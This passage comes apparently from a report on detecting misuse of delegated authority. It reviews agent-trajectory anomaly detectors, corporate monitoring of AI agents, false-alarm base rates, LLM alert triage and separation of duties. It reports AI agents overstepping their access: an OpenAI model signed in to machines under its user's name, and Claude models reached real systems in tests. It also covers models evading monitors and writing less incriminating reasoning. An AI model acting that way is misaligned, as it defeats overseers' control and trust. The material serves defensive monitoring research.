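A trajectory is the record of an agent's steps in one run. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three ways to detect a bad one.

The first approach looked for statistical outliers. A program converted each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the vectors. Standard detectors then looked for unusual averages. None had an F1 score above 0.69, because averaging obscures individual errors. One wrong step in ten, for example, contributes only a tenth of the average.

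Next, Advani trained a model to give each task and its proper trajectory similar vectors, so that a poor match would suggest an anomaly. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model still ignored the order of the steps and had trouble with trajectories in different formats.

The final system, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. It learns to do two things with these numbers: match the trajectory to its task, and rebuild the original sequence of steps. During training it minimises

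*L* = *L*(match) + 0.5 × *L*(rebuild).

The first term is large if the trajectory is closer to another task than to its own. The second is large if the program rebuilds the steps badly, which tends to happen when they come in an order it hasn't learned. A plan can therefore look anomalous because it is wrong for the task or because its steps make no sense in that order.

The table gives results for the constructed test set. Advani measured the 0.82 for task matching on separate validation data and did not report its precision or recall.

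| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest, averaged steps | 43% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Neural network, averaged steps | 86% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Task matching | | | 0.82 |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 93% | 98% | 0.95 |

The isolation forest's flags were right slightly less often than random flags, which would have been right about 46% of the time because that share of the test trajectories was anomalous. Gemini, a general language model asked to judge each trajectory, did better than Trajectory Guard. Trajectory Guard was faster, taking 32 milliseconds per trajectory compared with Gemini's 603.

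The false-positive rate in Advani's tests was about 5% overall, roughly 4% for trajectories written as structured tool calls and 10% for those written in plain language. These are estimates based on the precision, recall and numbers of test cases, because Advani doesn't state a false-positive rate.

Advani created these anomalies artificially by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into each of 836 good trajectories. In one example, an agent handling a family's phone contract also searches for new apps to download. This is easier to recognise as out of place than a change of bank details by an agent that works with bank details. The added steps also lengthen the trajectories, which could make them easier to detect. Advani acknowledges that testing on model-generated anomalies risks circularity.

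Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 cases in one outside collection of failed or attacked runs and 92% of 184 in another. These results are only a partial check because neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. The system also did worse on long trajectories, with an F1 of 0.96 for those of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

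### Locating the faulty step: TrajAD

A reviewer who learns only that a 30-step run is anomalous still has to read all 30 steps. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector to also identify the first faulty step. The system is meant to check an agent at regular intervals, stop it when something is wrong, and return it to the point just before the error. This works for a draft or a calculation, but it does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

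The training data came from good runs of 13 kinds of task in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. The researchers altered a step in each run and had a language model continue from there as if the error were real. The alteration might be a flawed thought, a wrong tool, a pointless detour, or a message that the task was finished, which the agent then ignored. Each altered run was paired with its original, giving 63,484 runs in total. Because the researchers had chosen where to put each error, they didn't have to label the runs afterwards. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the kind of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

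Locating an error was much harder than detecting one. Before training, the four-billion-parameter model behind TrajAD had a detection F1 of 70.4% (averaged over the normal and anomalous classes) and located the faulty step in 5.5% of cases. Training raised these figures to 81.8% and 53.8%. An answer counted as locating the error only if it gave the right step number and a description at least loosely similar to the right one, because early tests had shown that models often guessed the number without understanding the error.

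The researchers also trained a version without any examples from the simulated physical environments, then tested it on those environments. It detected anomalies nearly as well as a version trained on all five fields (83.1% against 83.8%), but located only 38.3% of the errors, while the other version located 52.5%. A company could perhaps use such a detector on a new kind of agent to decide which runs to read, but should be wary of relying on it to find the step where the error occurred.

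Liu and colleagues report no false-positive rate. If their precision of 82.9% and recall of 82.5% describe the anomalous class, the detector flagged about 17% of the normal runs. Many of its anomalies would not count as misuse. For example, an agent that cleans the same table twice wastes time but doesn't exceed its authority.

It is also unclear how often a natural failure has a single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up. Benchmarks often label the last step as faulty in such cases. On the data Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always chose the last step, without reading the run, was right between 67% and 96% of the time. TrajAD's altered steps usually come from the middle of a run, so this rule would not explain its score. The method may also suit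 misuse better than ordinary failure, because an unauthorised edit usually happens at a definite point.

### Anomalies that nobody planted

Naturally occurring anomalies are harder to collect than inserted ones. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 runs in which agents used tools to complete benchmark tasks, with no errors inserted. The researchers labelled the anomalies using a largely automated process that agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of a sample of 300. The anomalies included changing a record before resolving an ambiguity, sending something outside before checking it, and continuing after an error. These resemble the overreach of a lookup agent that "corrects" an account number from an old invoice.

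Of the 31,135 runs that passed the benchmark's own check, 9.3% contained an anomaly, so passing did not show that the agent had behaved properly. A company that checks only whether invoices get paid would miss anomalies like these.

Language models without special training flagged between 42% and 50% of the test runs, although only 14.8% were anomalous. Even if they had caught every anomaly, they would have flagged at least 32% of normal runs. A model trained on the labelled runs flagged 18.2% of the test runs and found 81% of the anomalies, for an F1 of 0.729. These figures imply a precision of about 66% and a false-positive rate of about 7%.

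Uber's detection system was less precise in use than on a benchmark. A fast language model screens every session and passes doubtful ones to a slower model, which can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and consult company policy. On a benchmark of 302 tasks built by Li and colleagues, the system found 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms. At Uber, where it processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly set off by Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% were real problems, most often passwords or keys exposed by accident.

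These results are compatible. The benchmark had only 260 legitimate tasks, so a false-positive rate of 1% could have produced no false alarms there, but the same rate would produce about 100 a day at Uber's volume. Li and colleagues add that many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those where an agent analysed a large body of code.

In the benchmark, the system found all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions, which are especially relevant to delegated authority. Five cases are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

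| Detector and test | Anomalies | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trajectory Guard, 1,836 runs | Constructed | 91% | About 5%, implied |
| TrajAD, a tenth of 63,484 runs | Constructed | 82% | Not reported |
| OpenClawBench detector, 2,646 runs | Natural, in benchmark tasks | 81% | About 7%, implied |
| Uber's system, 302 tasks | Constructed | 67% | 0% |
| Uber's system, in daily use | Natural | Unknown | Unknown; 49% of alerts were false |

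### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies use many coding agents internally, and some have published figures on how they monitor them. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system in which one of its strongest models reviews the work of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI had run it for five months on tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human safety and security teams. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as a model coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

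A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can handle. The share of cases the monitor missed has not been measured. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. But employees report only what they notice, and an agent's most worrying actions may be the ones that neither the employee nor the monitor detects.

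OpenAI came closer to measuring this in July, when it replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model was looking for a missing resource and signed in to other machines under its user's name without a good reason, then tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. This may have done little harm, but the agent clearly used its user's authority beyond the task.

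OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that by September OpenAI was monitoring full trajectories throughout the company and had extended monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

Fewer flags might mean better behaviour or less visible misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects its limits more often, so better behaviour is probably at least part of the explanation. But flag counts aren't a reliable way to compare two models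 if one is harder to monitor.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside firm's setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

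Anthropic's first search for similar incidents left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, so a better detector would not have found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A search that large needs a first filter that takes little compute. The first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude, which reviewed them and found the four known incidents again.

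### Current practice

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that companies running agents on its cloud keep a separate baseline for each agent, with measures that suit its work. These might be the number of emails sent and how often it retrieves different customers' data for a customer-support agent, or the commands it runs and how often it submits code for a coding agent. Most of these measures are counts, like those in the baselines for employees, but AWS also suggests scoring whether the agent uses the expected tools and completes its assigned task.

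When an anomaly is serious enough, AWS advises isolating the agent automatically, in this order:

1. Save a copy of its memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Notify the other workflows that depend on it, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

The order matters in the invoice example. Suppose the company isolates the lookup agent at 9:20, six minutes after the edit. The saved memory may contain the forged email that caused the edit. Revoking the agent's credentials prevents further edits even if someone restarts it. The notice gives the payment agent a chance to hold that afternoon's payment. AWS recommends testing the procedure every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return to work.

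Many companies are not ready to do this. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed security professionals for a report published in 2026. Pogorelec reports that nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins.

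Yet about 72% of the respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities than by people. These answers are less contradictory than they seem, because "non-human identities" include accounts that run nightly backups and pass data between programs. Such accounts do the same thing every day, and companies have monitored them for years.

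## What do false alarms cost, and what reduces them?

About half of the alerts that reach Uber's analysts are false, and many detectors do much worse. Better baselines would help, but part of the problem is that misuse is so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate work produces far more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive greatly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a result without considering how rare the disease is.

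Suppose that people and agents at a company use delegated authority in 50,000 sessions a day, and that 5 of these sessions are misuse. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, it produces:

- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- precision: 4.5 / 504.5 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are therefore about legitimate work. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*,

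precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Here *b* is 0.01%, so false alarms far outnumber true ones. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.9% to just 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. To have as many true alarms as false ones, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 legitimate sessions.

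A flagged session is about 90 times as likely to be misuse as an average one, so a flag may well justify a quick check, but not an accusation.

Axelsson's example was a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be right. In the published tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had at least ten times that rate. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that the problem remains and that people still lack a clear idea of what counts as a low false-positive rate.

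Even a low false-positive rate per session can lead to most honest employees being flagged. If the rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest employee with ten sessions a day would get at least one false flag on about one day in ten, and most such employees would be flagged within a month.

The figures are even more lopsided at a real security operations centre (the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts) studied in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts each day, and 0.01% of them came from true attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% correctly identified suspicious behaviour that had a business reason. More accurate detection of the same behaviour would not remove that last group, because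 the detector was already right about what happened and the reviewers needed to know why.

### How much time reviewers need

If each alarm takes 25 minutes to review, the 504 alarms a day in the example would take about 210 hours. That would occupy 26 people full time, and they would spend about 47 hours for each case of misuse they found.

The 25 minutes is an assumption. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, notes that the effort per alert has no standard measure and that most industry figures measure elapsed time instead of work. The model allows 10 minutes for a low-severity alert. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), three analysts with an AI assistant closed tickets in median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and one estimated that an unfamiliar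 ticket could take an hour without the assistant.

At 10 minutes per alarm, the company would still need 84 hours of review time a day. Alarms about delegated authority may also take longer to review than most, since the reviewer might have to reach the manager who granted the authority or phone a supplier.

A limit of ten false alarms a day would require a false-positive rate of no more than 0.02%. If the detector kept its recall of 90%, nearly a third of its alarms would be correct, and one person could review a day's alarms in about six hours.

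### Who pays for false alarms

False alarms first waste analysts' time, then make them less attentive. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

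Later experiments support him. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work in which some people trained on a set of alerts in which 12% were real, and others on a set in which 52% were real. Everyone then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on mostly false alarms recognised fewer of the real attacks and mistook more of the false alarms for attacks. This means they were worse at telling the two apart, rather than just quicker to dismiss alerts.

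Overloaded analysts also take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists suppressing alerts with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign. These shortcuts can leave real alerts unread. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the retailer Target, which happened despite alerts from a security vendor's product.

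False alarms harm the delegate when they interrupt legitimate work. Canale tested automatic containment, in which software acts on a language model's verdict without waiting for a person. The software contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes. People who reviewed every alert contained 32, but took a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment reduced reviews from 76 to 6 a day, but 2 of its 16 daily actions affected legitimate activity.

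A false alarm can stop an AI agent halfway through a job. If the company isolates the payment agent after it has paid 30 of 80 invoices, someone must find out which ones it paid before restarting it, or some suppliers may get paid twice. An approval gate that wrongly refuses a payment also causes delay, but it is easier to see what remains.

The harm to a wrongly suspected employee is harder to measure. Even a discreet check may involve reading private messages, and an accusation can damage someone's career before anyone has established the facts. In the Horizon case, the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls in its accounting records.

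False alarms may also fall unequally on different groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a program that flags people who match enough warning signs. Suppose such a program checks for 100 signs and flags anyone who shows at least five in a day. Everyone is honest, but people in one team show each sign by chance 1% of the time, while people in another team do so 2% of the time because their work passes through more monitored systems. People in the second team will be falsely flagged more often.

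| Signs needed for a flag | First team flagged | Second team flagged | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.37% | 5.3% | 14 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.45% | 54 |

Doubling a team's exposure to monitoring makes a false flag 14 times as likely. Raising the threshold reduces false flags for both teams but increases the ratio between their false-flag rates. The paper concludes that changing the threshold cannot remove such a disparity, and recommends measuring how heavily each group is monitored. Comparing employees only with their peers might also help.

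*Facade* (2024) describes a system Google built to detect insider threats and reports some precautions. Google checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among the final detections. It collects data only on potentially sensitive actions within company systems, leaves out personal accounts and general browsing, and ignores meetings that employees have marked as private. It publishes its methods internally, so employees can find out how the monitoring works. A company would also have to compare how often reviewers examine and clear people in different groups, because a check on the final detections would not show those differences.

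### When an alert is worth investigating

A company should investigate when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let *p* be the probability of misuse, *L* the loss that an investigation can still avert, *C* the cost of investigating, and *H* the harm to the person if they are innocent. The rule is to investigate if

*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*L* + *H*).

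Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a more compact version. An analyst should escalate an alert if the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The two rules agree if a false alarm costs *C* + *H* and a miss costs *L* − *C*, the loss minus what the investigation would have cost.

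The table applies the longer rule to a change of bank details flagged by the detector in the earlier example, so *p* is 0.9%. The sums of money are invented.

| Situation | *L* | *C* | *H* | Threshold | Worth doing? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Phone the supplier before payment | $20,000 | $25 | $0 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Interview the employee before payment | $20,000 | $100 | $500 | 2.9% | No |
| Phone the supplier after payment, when the bank can recover little | $2,000 | $25 | $0 | 1.3% | No |

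The phone call is worthwhile even when precision is too low to justify an interview. If the supplier denies having changed banks, the probability of misuse rises far above 2.9% and the interview becomes worthwhile too. The company should therefore start with cheap checks that don't involve accusing anyone, and apply the rule again after each one.

The table also shows that speed matters, because much less of the loss can be averted once the money has gone. But *L* should include future losses too. A thief who has already spent one payment may be about to divert another, which could still justify the late phone call.

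Putting a price on harm to an innocent person is crude, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

The rule needs a real probability, and most detectors don't supply one. The Brier score is a common measure of how well scores work as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Canale's noisy-OR method with the stronger discount scored 0.24, which is hardly better, and the tuned graph method scored 0.10. A company that has investigated enough past alerts with similar scores can estimate *p* more directly, as the fraction that turned out to be misuse.

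When reviewers have more alerts worth investigating than they have time for, each investigation also delays another. They should therefore start with the alerts that offer the greatest net benefit per minute of review.

### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting is meant to improve that order. Like noisy-OR fusion, it treats several weak signals about the same person or computer as more serious than one alone.

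*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of this approach. The test ranked the alerts in eight datasets and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| What raises an alert's rank | Mean AUROC |
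|---|---:|
| High severity, as rated by the author of the detection rule | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on the same computer within about a minute | 0.81 |
| Several kinds of alert on the same computer within about an hour | 0.87 |
| A kind of alert that was rare that day | 0.48 |
| A kind of alert that came at irregular times that day | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |
| The same combination, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

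For each dataset, Uetz and colleagues set the combination's weights using the other seven, so 0.92 is a fair estimate of how the method performs on data it has not seen. In the dataset with the lowest share of true alerts (44 of 9,186), the combination put 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the queue. Ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there.

This is a large improvement, but an analyst who read that top tenth would still review about 919 alerts, fewer than 5% of them true. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce a long queue when real attacks are rare.

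The best results also require waiting, because an alert's score includes alerts that came after it. The analyst must wait for half the period the score covers, which is 30 minutes for an hour-long period. In the invoice example, a half-hour delay would leave time to stop the afternoon's payment, but it is too long for an agent that finishes its work in seconds. When the score used only earlier alerts, the AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above that of severity alone.

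Rarity did no better than chance, although a discount for common signals worked well in Canale's own simulation. Rarity probably failed because some of the attacks Uetz and colleagues studied set off thousands of similar alerts, which made those attacks look common. In one dataset, the attack produced 98% of all alerts.

Such datasets don't closely resemble the misuse of delegated authority. The lookup agent's edit of the bank details is a single permitted action on an ordinary morning. It wouldn't produce a burst of alerts or several kinds of alert, so it would rank low on the two strongest signals in the table. A company that adopts this approach would need a separate scan for single dangerous actions, like Flynt's.

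Only one of the eight datasets contains real everyday activity from a company, though the method did very well on it. Uetz and colleagues also didn't test whether analysts became less tired or found more attacks. This gap is common in research on alert screening, as a review of 87 core studies by Ndichu and colleagues found only a few that tested a system in real use.

### Better rules and lasting exceptions

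A company can also write rules that produce fewer false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules create much more work when they look for indirect signs of an attack, send a separate alert for every repetition, or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. When a security operations centre applied better design principles, its workload fell without a loss of coverage.

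For delegated authority, this might mean reporting "the lookup agent changed bank details without an approval" once per grant, instead of reporting every edit to any record. A more specific rule creates less work but may miss a new kind of misuse.

More often, analysts add an exception to an existing rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule that reports when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Upgrades of the computer's own antivirus program kept setting it off, so a maintainer sensibly made the rule ignore changes by machine accounts, but set no end date for the exception.

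Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed how such exceptions changed over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules used by many organisations. Their program found 1,642 revisions that added exceptions and 304 that removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the additions the program had identified were correct.

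Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 87% of exceptions are still in force after three years. Maintainers remove most of the others within the first year. They suggest that exceptions last because people usually review a rule in response to an alarm, and an exception stops the alarm. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exception when its rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Of 71 such exceptions, 63 were still in place at the end of the study.

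Companies that use the SigmaHQ collection also get its exceptions, including those for software they have never installed. However, SigmaHQ is not a live security operations centre, and a company that tunes rules for its own systems might review them more often.

Exceptions are still worth having, since they contributed to the best results in Canale's simulation. The company could treat each one like a grant, with an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If staff clean up the supplier records every January, an exception for those bulk edits should end in February.

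Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend first reviewing existing exceptions that are broad and depend on something an ordinary user can control. These made up 12% of exceptions based on file locations. Another 18% were narrow and depended on locations that only a privileged user can change, which the two researchers consider good engineering that reviewers should leave alone.

### Letting a language model close alerts

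A language model can read every alert and close the ones that look harmless. Canale gave models each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the people and devices involved. The model could close an alert that it judged harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

This removed about 90% of the false alarms, but the models also closed many alerts about real attacks. An attack counts as lost in the table only if no alert about it remained open.

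| Setup | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Under the limits in the third row, the model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. These limits kept alerts open for six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed without them, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

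Canale then built a fuller system, in which a better detector passed alerts to Gemini 4. Rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 went directly to analysts. The model reviewed the rest, and could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulations, the detector found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. The other 25 depended on the model, and none were missed. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

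The model did not judge all 25 attacks correctly. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but every attack had at least one other alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. Across all six simulations, it missed 4 of 48, or about 8%.

The fixed rules accounted for only part of the improvement. Without the confidence limit, the model would have missed four more attacks in the first three simulations. The detector made a larger difference. In one simulation, replacing a simpler detector with the better one raised the share of all attacks that reached analysts after Gemini 4's screening from 37% to 67%, with the same number of false alarms.

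A model's stated confidence is also a weak safeguard. A small model that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it from closing an alert, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The rule that sent high-risk alerts directly to analysts still worked because it didn't depend on the model's confidence. Such rules also matter because someone who can write to the records a model reads may be able to make misuse look legitimate.

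In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found similar losses when models could search for their own evidence. They gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and tried five ways of organising its investigation. The model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts in every case.

The models often treated a lack of evidence as a sign that an alert was false. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own decisions made them worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

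Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among three agents. The first investigates and proposes a decision, the second challenges that decision without seeing the first's reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the share that were real.

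The test may have been unusually easy, though. Two detection rules, both about web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have found 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm. Misuse of delegated authority is harder to separate from legitimate use, because the lookup agent's fraudulent edit would trigger the same rule as a genuine one.

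A model can also advise analysts and leave the decision to them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), analysts who saw a model's verdicts on suspicious emails spent 53% more time on each malicious one. They were no more likely than other analysts to confirm the model's correct warnings, which suggests they were not simply copying it. They spent 11% less time per email overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Analysts also tended to agree with the model about harmless emails, so having them check every email it cleared added little protection.

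### More sessions, same reviewers

All these remedies become less effective as a company grows, unless the number of reviewers grows too. If reviewers can handle ten false alarms a day, a company with 50,000 daily sessions can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.02%, but one with 500,000 can tolerate only 0.002%. To reach the lower rate, an equally accurate detector would need a stricter threshold, so it would miss more misuse.

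This happened in Canale's simulation, where making the company ten times larger roughly halved one method's recall within the budget. The obstacle was analysts' attention rather than computing power, which cost less than $0.0003 per million events for any of the detectors.

Some methods keep the number of alarms steady as a company grows, but they can also give less weight to signals of real misuse. In Canale's simulation, noisy-OR with the stronger discount raised 31 false alarms a day at the original size and 34 at ten times the size. If a rule goes from firing 10 times a day to 100 because the company is larger, the discount leaves each of its signals, including those from real misuse, with an eleventh of its original score instead of half. Measuring how often a rule fires per person or per agent would avoid this effect, but the number of false alarms would then grow with the company.

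Axelsson predicted in 2000 that faster computers would produce more records to examine without a matching increase in intrusions, so the base rate would fall. AI agents could have the same effect on delegated authority. If each employee starts using ten agents, the company may have ten times as many sessions to monitor and no more people to review the alarms.

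## How does separation of duties limit what one delegate can do?

Separation of duties can limit the harm any one delegate does, whether or not a detector has flagged anything, so it is useful to a company whose reviewers cannot keep up with the alarms.

### The two-key principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. No single accident, lie or dishonest keyholder is then enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

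Twelve years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on keeping military secrets and neglected businesses, which mainly need to stop people falsifying records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal, which combined separation of duties with an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", meaning that users can change data only through approved programs.

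Dividing a task helps only if the second party might refuse. The fraud in the invoice example already requires two agents, since the lookup agent can't pay invoices and the payment agent can't edit supplier records. But the payment agent pays into whatever account is on file, so someone who controls the lookup agent can change the account and divert the payment without controlling the payment agent.

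### Static separation, dynamic separation and dual authorization

Under static separation, no one may hold two conflicting roles. If the company made "edit suppliers" and "pay invoices" mutually exclusive, the employee who pays invoices couldn't change bank details or give an agent permission to do so. This rule is easy to check from a list of roles, but it also prevents the employee from correcting the details of any supplier, even one they never pay.

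Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but not use both on the same case. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives an example in which a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Any clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for other vouchers. In the invoice example, the employee could update one supplier's account and pay another supplier, but could not pay an invoice into an account they had changed.

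The software therefore has to remember who did what. Sandhu's solution copies the paper form, which carries its own signatures. Each voucher starts with a list of steps and roles, and the software replaces each role with a name as the work proceeds:

```
prepare:  Tom
approve:  Dick
issue:    clerk
```

If Tom now tries to issue the cheque, the software blocks him because his name is already on the voucher. A company's account lasts for years and has too many entries to carry its whole history this way, so Sandhu lets people change it only through a voucher. Supplier records could work similarly. The lookup agent couldn't edit them directly and would have to submit a change request that carried its own list of names.

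Sandhu also wants to stop a supervisor from approving cheques for an account the same supervisor opened. That rule links two separate records. The invoice example needs the same kind of rule because the change of bank details and the payment are separate transactions.

Sandhu writes that Clark and Wilson considered dynamic separation of duties so difficult that it should be optional at most. Sandhu disagreed, and so did Nash and Poland, who described a dynamic policy from commercial practice and argued that software can enforce it efficiently.

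*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces separation of duties from accounting to control AC-5 of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Dual authorization is simpler, since two authorised parties approve one action. Control AC-3(2) in the same catalogue requires a system to enforce approval by two people for whichever commands the organisation chooses. In the invoice example, the company might choose changes to bank details, so that each change takes effect only after both the employee and a manager approve it.

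In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) apply AC-3(2) to the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that training produces, which a foreign state might try to steal. Two people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five clearance levels. Thiergart and colleagues consider the control particularly important here because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. They suggest enforcing it with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic secret between people so that none of them can act alone.

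### How a grant can defeat separation

Wang, Li and Chen (2008), in *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems*, show how two people can get around such rules by delegating to each other. In their example, one treasurer must prepare a cheque and a different treasurer must approve it. A treasurer who is ill may transfer the role to a clerk. Alice is a treasurer and Bob is a clerk, and they want to steal money:

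1. Alice transfers her role to Bob.
2. Bob prepares a cheque payable to Alice.
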